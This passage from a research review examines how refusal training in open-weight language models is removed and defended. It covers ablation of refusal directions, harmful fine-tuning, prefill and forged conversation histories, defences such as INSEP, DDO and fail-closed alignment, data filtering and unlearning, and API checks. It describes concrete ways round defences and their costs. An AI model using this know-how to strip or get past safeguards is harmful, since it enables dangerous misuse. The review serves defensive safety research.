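Most edits do little damage to a model's abilities. In the largest model from each of the five families that Arditi and colleagues studied, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Across Young's 42 main edited models, each model's average score on five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Some edits did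 much more damage. In Gemma-4-31B, the correction for rescaling lowered refusals by a further 20 points, but it left the model's average score 21 points below the unedited model's and its score on one programming test 53 points below.

### What default refusal is worth

Default refusal is only a small obstacle to someone who can edit the weights. In Young's study, a search on one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with the optimisation-based one. After the best edits found in that limited search, the five newer models refused between 0.6% and 18% of harmful prompts, compared with between 74% and 90% before. An attacker can search for longer, try another method, or prefill answers to the prompts that the edited model still refuses.

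A developer can still report how well a model withstood particular edits, provided it names the methods, the number of runs, the judge and the effect on the model's abilities. Such a result does not guarantee that the model will resist another method, as the two edits of Gemma-4-31B show.

A deployer who edits the weights for a legitimate reason, such as reducing needless refusals, may also make the model refuse fewer dangerous requests. Refusals of harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of Young's 42 edited models, and in nearly all of them refusals of harmful prompts fell too.

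## Training refusal to withstand editing

Before releasing a model, a developer can try to train it so that its refusals are harder to remove by editing. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences in the past few years. Many work well against the edit their designers had in mind, so the harder test is whether they still work when an attacker tries a different one.

### The developer moves first

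A developer who releases a model's weights has one chance to defend them, because it cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded. The attacker, here a malicious deployer with its own copy, can study the weights, test an edit, and return to the original file if the edit fails. Brugere and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited computing time who chooses the prompts, the layer and the strength of the edit, while the developer never sees those prompts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, also assume that the attacker knows which defence the developer used. They base this on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything except its key is public, though a downloadable model has no secret key.

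The attacker can also change method. Harmful fine-tuning is the broadest form of editing. The attacker collects harmful requests x, pairs each with a compliant answer y, and runs ordinary training to reduce

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Directional ablation makes one prescribed change to the weights. Fine-tuning can change every weight in whatever way lowers the loss, so it can undo refusal training and also teach the model something new. It takes more computation than ablation but doesn't necessarily need much data. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough.

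### Four families of defence

Some defences simulate the attack during training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposes abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART copies the model, removes the refusal direction from the copy, and adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy is less likely to give harmful answers. An earlier method, ReFAT, also trains the model to refuse while a refusal direction is removed. The protection depends on the real attack resembling the simulated one, so it may fail if the attacker calculates the direction differently.

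Recovery training and similar methods extend refusal over more tokens of the answer, while fail-closed alignment builds several refusal directions into the model. Spreading refusal out in these ways helps only if the attacker cannot remove or bypass all of it at once.

A developer can also hide the refusal direction behind a decoy. Muhamed and colleagues' method, DDO, repurposes a few of the model's least important neurons. When a harmful request activates the refusal direction, these neurons add a large signal in directions at right angles to it. An attacker who compares average activations then finds mostly the decoy, and removing it leaves refusal largely intact. The defence takes about two minutes to apply on one processor. It cut the success rate of standard ablation on Llama 3 8B from 85% to 1.8%, and kept it below 10% in six model families. But the attacker can remove the decoy, calculate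 a new direction from the edited model, and repeat. This raised the worst-case success rate on Llama 3 8B to 65%. DDO is also designed for attackers who have no copy of the model from before the defence and do not fine-tune.

The remaining family tries to make harmful fine-tuning slow or self-defeating. TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures how strongly the resulting model prefers harmful answers to refusals. It then adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would end in a safer model. SEAM instead makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Let g_harm and g_benign be the gradients of the loss on harmful and harmless answers. A small training step of size η on harmful data changes the loss on harmless answers by about

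−η (g_harm · g_benign)

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions. The product in brackets is then negative, so each step towards harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. Both methods assume the attacker has to fine-tune the model. A model that already has the relevant knowledge may give harmful answers after a much simpler attack.

### INSEP: hiding the refusal direction

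INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, targets the comparison of average activations that directional ablation relies on. For each request, let p be its activation along the refusal direction r. INSEP measures how separable the two groups are at each layer:

d = (average p on harmful − average p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless)

If the averages are 5 and 2 and both variances are 0.5, then d = 9. If training moves the averages to 3.1 and 2.9 and raises both variances to 1, d falls to 0.02, and comparing the averages reveals very little. Because d is divided by the variances, training cannot lower it just by shrinking all the activations.

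At each step, the method draws 128 requests of each kind, picks the 64 harmful and 64 harmless ones that are easiest to tell apart, and adjusts the weights to reduce d. It recalculates r every time, as an attacker would. The full objective is

loss = λ₁ (d/d₀) + λ₂ R + λ₃ C + λ₄ P

where d₀ is the separability before training and the λs set the balance. R keeps the model's refusals of harmful requests, C keeps its answers to harmless ones, and P trains it to refuse after a compliant prefill. The first term matters most for resisting ablation. When Brugere and colleagues dropped it on Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score after standard ablation rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Without C, the model became less harmful but also refused too much and wrote incoherent answers.

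The model must still recognise harmful requests, or it could not refuse them. In Llama-3.2-1B, a harmful request scored higher along the refusal direction than a harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% afterwards, which is about chance. Another direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but removing it did not disable refusal.

Brugere and colleagues then compared seven defences, including their own, under five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights: standard ablation, two variants of it, and an automated search over layers and strengths. The fifth attack is prefill. The defences included ART, ReFAT and AMRA, which disguises refusal activations under random aliases. Three others harden models more generally: LAT trains against disturbed activations, RR redirects the activations that harmful requests produce,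 and Booster aims to resist harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained each defence three times per model and repeated three of the weight edits three times on each trained model.

The table gives average harm scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The composite in the last column is the product of three numbers: 1 minus average harm; the lowest of the model's scores for coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless requests; and the share of its general knowledge score that it kept.

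| Defence | Standard ablation | Automated search | Prefill | Average of five attacks | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.083 | 0.799 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.162 | 0.378 |
| LAT | 0.436 | 0.506 | 0.003 | 0.225 | 0.517 |
| RR | 0.281 | 0.571 | 0.161 | 0.308 | 0.563 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.352 | 0.556 |
| Booster | 0.353 | 0.645 | 0.273 | 0.377 | 0.474 |
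| None | 0.455 | 0.820 | 0.339 | 0.499 | 0.469 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.704 | 0.503 | 0.586 | 0.391 |

INSEP had the highest composite score on all eight models, and on seven when only the most harmful attack counted. AMRA had the lowest composite score but would have ranked second on harm scores alone. On Gemma-2-2B, it reduced average harm to 0.007, but only 17% of the model's answers addressed the question. Models with ReFAT were more harmful after the attacks than models with no defence. Brugere and colleagues trained every defence themselves with its published settings, so better settings might improve some of these results.

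INSEP's advantage shrinks when the attacker can take the refusal direction from other tokens. In the main tests, the attacker took it from the last token of the prompt, where INSEP had reduced separability. Letting the attacker choose among the last five tokens raised the worst-case harm score on Llama-3.2-1B from 0.146 to 0.328. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered the score to 0.133 but took more than three times as many steps. The researchers did not test an attacker who uses optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model.

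The main comparison also leaves out harmful fine-tuning because it defeated every defence about equally. After 100 fine-tuning steps, Llama-3.2-1B with INSEP had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. The other six defences scored between 0.705 and 0.790.

### Fail-closed alignment: building in spares

In engineering, a fail-closed system defaults to the safe state when part of it breaks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* applies this idea to refusal. The method uses optimisation to find a direction whose removal disables refusal, removes it during training, and teaches the model to refuse without it. The method then finds the next direction and removes both. After k rounds, the training changes each activation h on harmful requests to

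h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are k vectors of length 1, at right angles to one another, that together cover every direction found so far. After ten rounds, the model should have several ways to refuse that do not depend on one another.

In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. The researchers also trained a comparison version with just the latest direction removed in each round. Attack success against that version climbed to 97% as they removed the ten directions, so training needs to remove all the earlier directions at once. An attacker could instead remove one newly optimised direction, which gave a success rate of 17% against the fail-closed Llama model. Across four models and two ways of finding the direction, the rate averaged 2.5%, compared with 52% to 93% for the individual models before the training.

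Results against prefill attacks were much less consistent. Training reduced the average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate after training was at most 5.5% in three models and over 83% in Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B had spare refusal directions, yet a compliant opening still led it to answer. Spare directions therefore protect a model against the loss of one direction, but not necessarily against an attack that bypasses refusal another way. The study covers only models that do not reason before they answer, and reasoning models may refuse through different mechanisms.

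### Defences against the wrong attack

Kuo and colleagues tested whether models with TAR or SEAM, two defenses against fine-tuning, could withstand attacks that involve no training. They ablated one layer at a time at several strengths, producing 96 edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The attack counted as successful on a request if any version answered it harmfully. They also tried one simple, fixed prefill. The table gives the attack success rates on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests.

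| Defence | No attack | Prefill | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM made the model safer in normal use but barely helped against ablation, which succeeded on 96% of requests from another collection, AdvBench. TAR appeared more resistant, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68% to 47%. TAR's resistance also varied between experiments. In a later comparison by the same researchers, with the same model and collection, ablation succeeded against it 83% of the time.

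In the same comparison, adding ART to the ordinary model cut the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but left that of fine-tuning at 77%. With TAR and ART together, the rates were 67% for ablation and 43% for fine-tuning. Defences can therefore complement each other, although the combined version still failed often.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of fine-tuning in *TamperBench*. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, five of which were versions of Llama 3 8B with a published defence. Eight kinds were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on benign data, and the ninth disturbed the model's internal representations as it ran. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a difficult knowledge test by no more than 10%. This limit excluded attacks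 that made a model compliant but useless.

All 21 models reached a worst-case harm score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended Llama model reached 0.88, and a defence called CRL, which separates the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests, lowered this only to 0.87. TAR lowered it by 0.12, but even before the attack, the TAR version answered only 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. The most harmful attack on 14 of the models was fine-tuning that included wording borrowed from jailbreaks.

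Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. With four of the defences, including Booster, the two models that already had safety training ended within 0.04 of their undefended harm scores. Two other defences ruined the Llama models' general abilities and still left high harm scores after the attacks. Most of the evidence comes from models with no more than 8 billion parameters, but smaller tests on models with 32 and 70 billion found similar vulnerability.

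### The case for a cost floor

These failures show that a determined attacker usually gets through, but raising the minimum effort an attack takes could still be useful, since many would-be attackers have little skill or patience. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making removal closer in effort to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues point out that an attacker's easiest route is a public editing tool. After 200 trials with one such tool, the best edit of Llama 3 8B had a success rate of 88.7% without DDO and 18% with it.

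The best evidence that training can raise the cost of fine-tuning comes from PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*. Rehearsing a long attack before every training step would be too expensive, so PATCHER runs 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change for the next 1,000 steps of defensive training. If θ stands for the weights and δ for the recorded change, the training reduces

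α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers and α sets how much weight the attacked model gets. The model learns to refuse both before and after the simulated attack.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful answers and mathematics problems. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2% with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary refusal training. PATCHER's training had used examples from the same source as the attack data, though not the same examples. With harmful examples from a second source, the rates were 37.1% and 70.4%. With a third source, they were 71.4% and 76.1%, so most of PATCHER's advantage disappeared. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples.

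In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in theory how a developer can slow fine-tuning. Training moves downhill on the loss and must take small steps where the loss curves sharply. With the fastest standard method on a simple bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature, so a hundredfold increase in curvature requires about ten times as many steps.

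SpecDef raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3. The developer can replace it with two layers, one that multiplies by 3,000 and one that multiplies by 0.001. An input of 1 still gives 3. But adding 0.001 to the second number raises the output by 3, while adding 0.001 to the original layer's 3 would have raised it by 0.001. Training must therefore take very small steps.

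In this example, an attacker can undo the defence by multiplying the two numbers back together. Rosati and colleagues prove a similar limit for a broad class of methods that slow training down, including their own. An attacker who knows enough can restore fast training, and the work required grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

The measured slowdown can also depend on a single training setting, such as the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues retrained defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B on weapons-related biology questions. At the slowest learning rate, the TAR version's accuracy rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps. At a faster rate, it reached 64% after about 66 steps. The experiment measures how quickly a model relearns knowledge, not how quickly it stops refusing. Even so, a developer who tested only the slowest rate would have greatly overestimated how much retraining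 it takes to overcome the defense.

Training refusal to withstand editing can reduce accidental damage by careless deployers, who do not search for the most damaging setting, even when it does little against a deliberate attack. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, fine-tuning on benign data gave the undefended Llama model an average harm score of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the version with CRL. They also tried a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster against this attack, it cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defences they tuned still scored at least 0.82.

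### From success rates to costs

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate to 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. At Young's median of 81 minutes for the slower kind of search, 20 attempts would take about 27 hours. That might deter a casual user, but not someone willing to spend a few days working on a weapon.

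Real attempts are not independent, however, and a 10% success rate can arise in different ways. If every attempt works on the same 10% of requests, 20 attempts unlock no more requests than one. If one edit in ten removes refusals altogether, the attacker has an 88% chance of finding such an edit within 20 tries and can then use it for every request.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* includes a test in which an attacker repeatedly sends randomly altered versions of the same request. Against the fail-closed Llama 2 7B, this worked on 8.4% of requests within 1,200 attempts and on 14.0% within 7,200. If all the requests had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 41%. Some requests are evidently much less vulnerable than others, so further attempts bring diminishing returns.

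Kuo and colleagues found that one randomly chosen edit of the SEAM model worked on 4% of AdvBench requests, and 20 random edits together worked on 49%. When they first tried the edits on a separate set of requests and kept the best one, that single edit worked on 84%. The average success rate of a random edit is therefore a poor guide to how difficult the attack is for someone who can test edits and keep the best.

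Any claim about the minimum effort needed to overcome refusal training has to be based on the least demanding successful attack that testers can find, counting the effort spent on failed attempts and on searching for good settings. Testers need to tune each attack against the defended model and try fine-tuning, ablation and prefill, separately and together. They should repeat both the defensive training and the attacks, since chance affects both, and check that the attacked model is still capable. They should also report how success grows with the number of attempts and how much of that growth comes from choosing the best edit.

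Tests by people outside the team that built a defence are particularly important. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that studies of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. Developers rarely publish the results of adversarial fine-tuning tests on their own releases. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

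With such evidence, a developer could say, for example, that an outside team spent 500 processor-hours on a stated list of attacks, and that no edited model both answered more than 20% of a fixed set of harmful requests and kept 90% of its original test scores. That claim would hold only for attackers with similar methods and resources, and only until someone published an edited copy of the model or an attack that needed fewer resources.

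## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Prefill, forged turns, steering and ablation all make a model more willing to answer, but they add no knowledge. If the model never learned the facts that a harmful answer requires, these attacks produce a fluent answer that is vague or wrong. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on text from which they had removed medical content. One of these models replied fluently that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. Another answer was circular, attributing a red eye to a combination of factors, "including a combination of factors".

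Removing a subject from the training text in this way is called pretraining data filtering. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text and picks up most of its knowledge. A model trained to refuse still has the answer in its weights, where an attacker can reach it. If the answer isn't there, no wording of the request will produce it. Lack of knowledge is therefore the only safeguard inside the model that can still work when the deployer controls the entire context, and it works only until the deployer supplies the missing facts.

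### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text on biology relevant to biological weapons. They used proxy knowledge, facts related to such weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and rejects those it labels dangerous. Building and running the pipeline took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and rejects every document the list flags. On a labelled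 test set, the list flagged 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions were easy to game. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%, and three other models all answered 32% of the questions correctly without seeing the question text. The researchers dropped those questions. They also ran a second test in which the model never sees the options together, and the software checks which answer the model considers most probable. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

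| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and filtering hardly changed their general ability. But the unfiltered model did not score high either. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size that was trained on far more text, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment measured factual recall, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

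### How much retraining the filter withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter had removed. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous text. The filtered models resisted best in all but one comparison, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards. The exception was an attack that altered the activations directly. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the harder test, so it may have improved their guessing more than their knowledge.

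When the researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models knew no more about the dangerous subjects than before. A careless deployer who fine-tunes a filtered model may therefore weaken its refusals but won't restore the missing biology knowledge unless the new training data contains it.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50 and that someone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. The data may cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect good training data to be the main obstacle. Nobody knows how much of that work a malicious deployer would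 have to repeat.

Adding false information to the training data did not help. The team had another model rewrite the dangerous papers with incorrect facts, then trained the filtered models on the results as well. These models often scored higher on the biology tests than before, perhaps because the false papers still familiarised them with the subject's vocabulary.

### Supplying the missing knowledge through the context

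A model can use information in its context that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question with and without the abstract in the context. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well.

Circuit breaking prevented this because it also disrupts how the model processes dangerous text in the context. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore cover different weaknesses, and models with both resisted several attacks better than models with either alone. But none of the defences worked when the attackers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract.

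The result has two possible readings. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. Their questions were also meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract at hand, so they tested reading comprehension more than expertise. On the other hand, models increasingly search the web and combine what they find over many steps. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports from earlier work that web browsing substantially improves models' results on tests of biological risk.

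A filtered model might still be worse at researching the topics left out of its training. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. Until someone does, a developer cannot assume that a filtered model with a search tool is much less capable than an unfiltered one.

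### Where filtering works poorly

OpenAI filtered the training data for its open model gpt-oss, with little apparent effect. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused GPT-4o's filter for weapons-related material and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. To test the effect of the halving, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. They trained both models to stop refusing, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

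This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than discarding every flagged document. A model trained on fifty mentions of a fact instead of a hundred will probably still learn it. Casper and colleagues add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering.

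Filtering also does little about propensities, which are tendencies such as being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered version was only slightly harder to fine-tune into giving harmful answers, and much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of compliance. The researchers suggest that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special facts to be abusive. If so, filtering cannot replace refusal training for harassment or fraudulent emails.

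Computer security is also difficult to filter because repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding the flaw and understanding how it works, so text that teaches defence also teaches attack. Removing all of this text would make the model useless to defenders, while removing only finished attack tools would leave most of the underlying skill. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem and note that filtering has worked better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics within them.

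### Why unlearned knowledge returns

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, and a developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long and expensive training run. Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a finished model instead. In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a widely used method, the developer fine-tunes the model to reduce

loss = ‖h(dangerous text) − c u‖² + α ‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖²

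where h stands for the model's activations at a chosen layer, h₀ for the original model's activations, u for a random direction, c for a fixed strength, and α for the balance between the two goals. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards meaningless values. The second keeps everything else as it was.

In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on WMDP questions from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while its general knowledge score fell by only three points. The low WMDP score could mean that the model has lost the facts, or that it still has them but can no longer retrieve them.

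Retraining on harmless text can show whether a model lacks knowledge or only suppresses it, because such text cannot teach the missing facts. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five unlearning methods, including RMU, to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until it answered none of the targeted questions correctly. After fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instructions, most of the unlearned versions recovered some of the knowledge, which must still have been in their weights. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* recovered nothing after similar fine-tuning.

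The RMU formula may explain why, since it doesn't require the weights that store a fact to change. Fine-tuning can reduce the loss just by diverting the activations that would normally lead to the fact, and later training only has to undo the diversion to recover it. In a small-scale example from *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to suppress a secret it had memorised, but a probe could still detect the secret in the activations with perfect accuracy. One to three steps of training on the secret brought it back, although this is weaker evidence because such training would teach the secret anyway.

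The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes most unlearning methods as behavioural suppression, which holds up against people who can only send ordinary prompts. These methods therefore share refusal training's weakness against anyone who can change the weights.

### Newer methods and larger models

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a few revealing sentences. They recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. Both methods had more effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues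 cite a 2026 study by Roland and others that found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

Refusal training still worked after token filtering, but it worked poorly after document filtering. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions. The best token-filtered version declined these about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered version refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters whole documents should therefore check whether the model can still learn to refuse selectively.

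Another approach accepts that some dangerous text will get past any filter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as dangerous changes only that part, and the developer trains the model on harmless text with that part switched off. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part. Dangerous text that nobody labelled still tends to change mainly the reserved part, so the method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the deleted biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million after RMU. It also took 92 million after strict filtering, so the method resisted retraining no better than strict filtering did. The method needed about 6% more compute to reach the same level of general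 knowledge.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. A model with about 1 billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much fine-tuning, but still only about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

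Maiwald and colleagues ran a larger test on protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As with language models, larger models lost more ability and cost more to restore, but restoring even the largest cost at most about $80. The filter also worked unevenly, with most of the decline in predicting the effects of mutations coming from one family of viruses and almost none from some others.

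The table compares the amounts of fine-tuning that undid data filtering in four studies.

| Study | Model size | Missing knowledge | Fine-tuning needed | What counted as recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Up to 305 million tokens | Answering test questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47–79 of computing | Predicting viral proteins |
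| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | Predicting medical papers |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85–92 million tokens | Predicting biology articles |

The token counts differ by a factor of about 3,000, and model size does not explain the difference. The studies removed different subjects and defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the fastest learning rate for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues report a single rate for their attacks. A token count measured in one study therefore cannot support a promise about a different model or subject.

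### What the developer can promise

A developer who promises a capability limit has to specify the subject, the test and the amount of fine-tuning the promise covers. The developer might promise that, without outside documents or tools, its model scores no better than guessing on a stated set of virology questions, and that it still scores below an unfiltered version after 100 million tokens of fine-tuning on a stated collection of papers. Such a promise holds for any system prompt and any opening to the answer, provided that neither contains the missing facts. It also holds if someone removes the model's refusals.

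Each resource the deployer adds weakens the promise. A single document can supply the answer to a question, and a search tool can supply many documents without the deployer needing to know which ones matter. A developer who expects customers to connect the model to the web should therefore test it with web access. Training data does more lasting damage, because the knowledge stays in the weights and passes to anyone who receives a copy of the retrained model. If the deployer has the weights, a suitable dataset and a hundred dollars, leaving the knowledge out only sets a minimum cost for restoring it, and most of that cost may lie in assembling the dataset.

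## What a provider can promise over a hosted API

Over a hosted API, the deployer controls only the text it sends, and the provider decides which text to accept and what to do with the answer. A promise about refusals therefore depends on these decisions as well as on the model.

### From recommending prefill to rejecting it

Anthropic once encouraged customers to use prefill, which deployers sent as a final assistant message. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, which had examples for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommended prefill for skipping introductions, producing JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play.

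That changed with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to the *Model Migration Guide*, both models return an error if a request includes a prefill, and most developers who relied on prefill should switch to a setting that controls the output format. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Fable 5.1 keeps the rule. Fable 5.1 also rejects requests that force a tool call, another way for a caller to determine how the model's turn begins.

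The rule broke software that still used prefill. In June 2026, someone complained on Google's developer forum, in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, that more than 70% of requests were failing. According to the error message, a conversation must end with a user message.

Rejecting prefill leaves much of the weakness in place, because a conversation that ends with a user message can still contain invented assistant turns, which OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec also allows. Nor does it make the model itself more resistant, and Anthropic still measured the weakness in Claude Sonnet 5. The server provides the protection, so anyone who ran the same weights elsewhere would not have it.

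### Preserved thinking

Since September 2026 Anthropic has also restricted some changes to the conversation history. Its recent models reason before they answer, and the API returns this reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The caller sees at most Anthropic's summary of the reasoning. The caller's software sends the block back with the next request, together with the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages, so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether everything before the block is the same as when the model produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed.

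The check is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs without permission. A caller could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way can gain capabilities without the matching safeguards. The check therefore supports safety indirectly, because a provider cannot monitor or withdraw a distilled model running on someone else's machines.

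On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it is mandatory only for accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation abuse among new accounts. Older accounts can opt in on Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Four of the models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also tie each block to the account that produced it and any linked accounts. This makes it harder for distillers to move their transcripts to a new account after a ban.

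The check is a weak defence against forged history. If a deployer replaces an early refusal with an invented agreement to comply, the thinking blocks from later turns no longer match the conversation, so the API returns an error. But the deployer can ask the API to drop those blocks, and the model then continues from the invented agreement without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic offers this option because legitimate software also edits histories, for instance to shorten long conversations.

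A caller who invents an entire conversation need not include any thinking blocks, so the API has nothing to check. Anthropic's developer documentation also explains how to add a turn from another company's model as ordinary text at the end of the history. The provider can therefore promise that any earlier reasoning shown to the model belongs to the current conversation, but not that the conversation is genuine.

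### One model with two sets of safeguards

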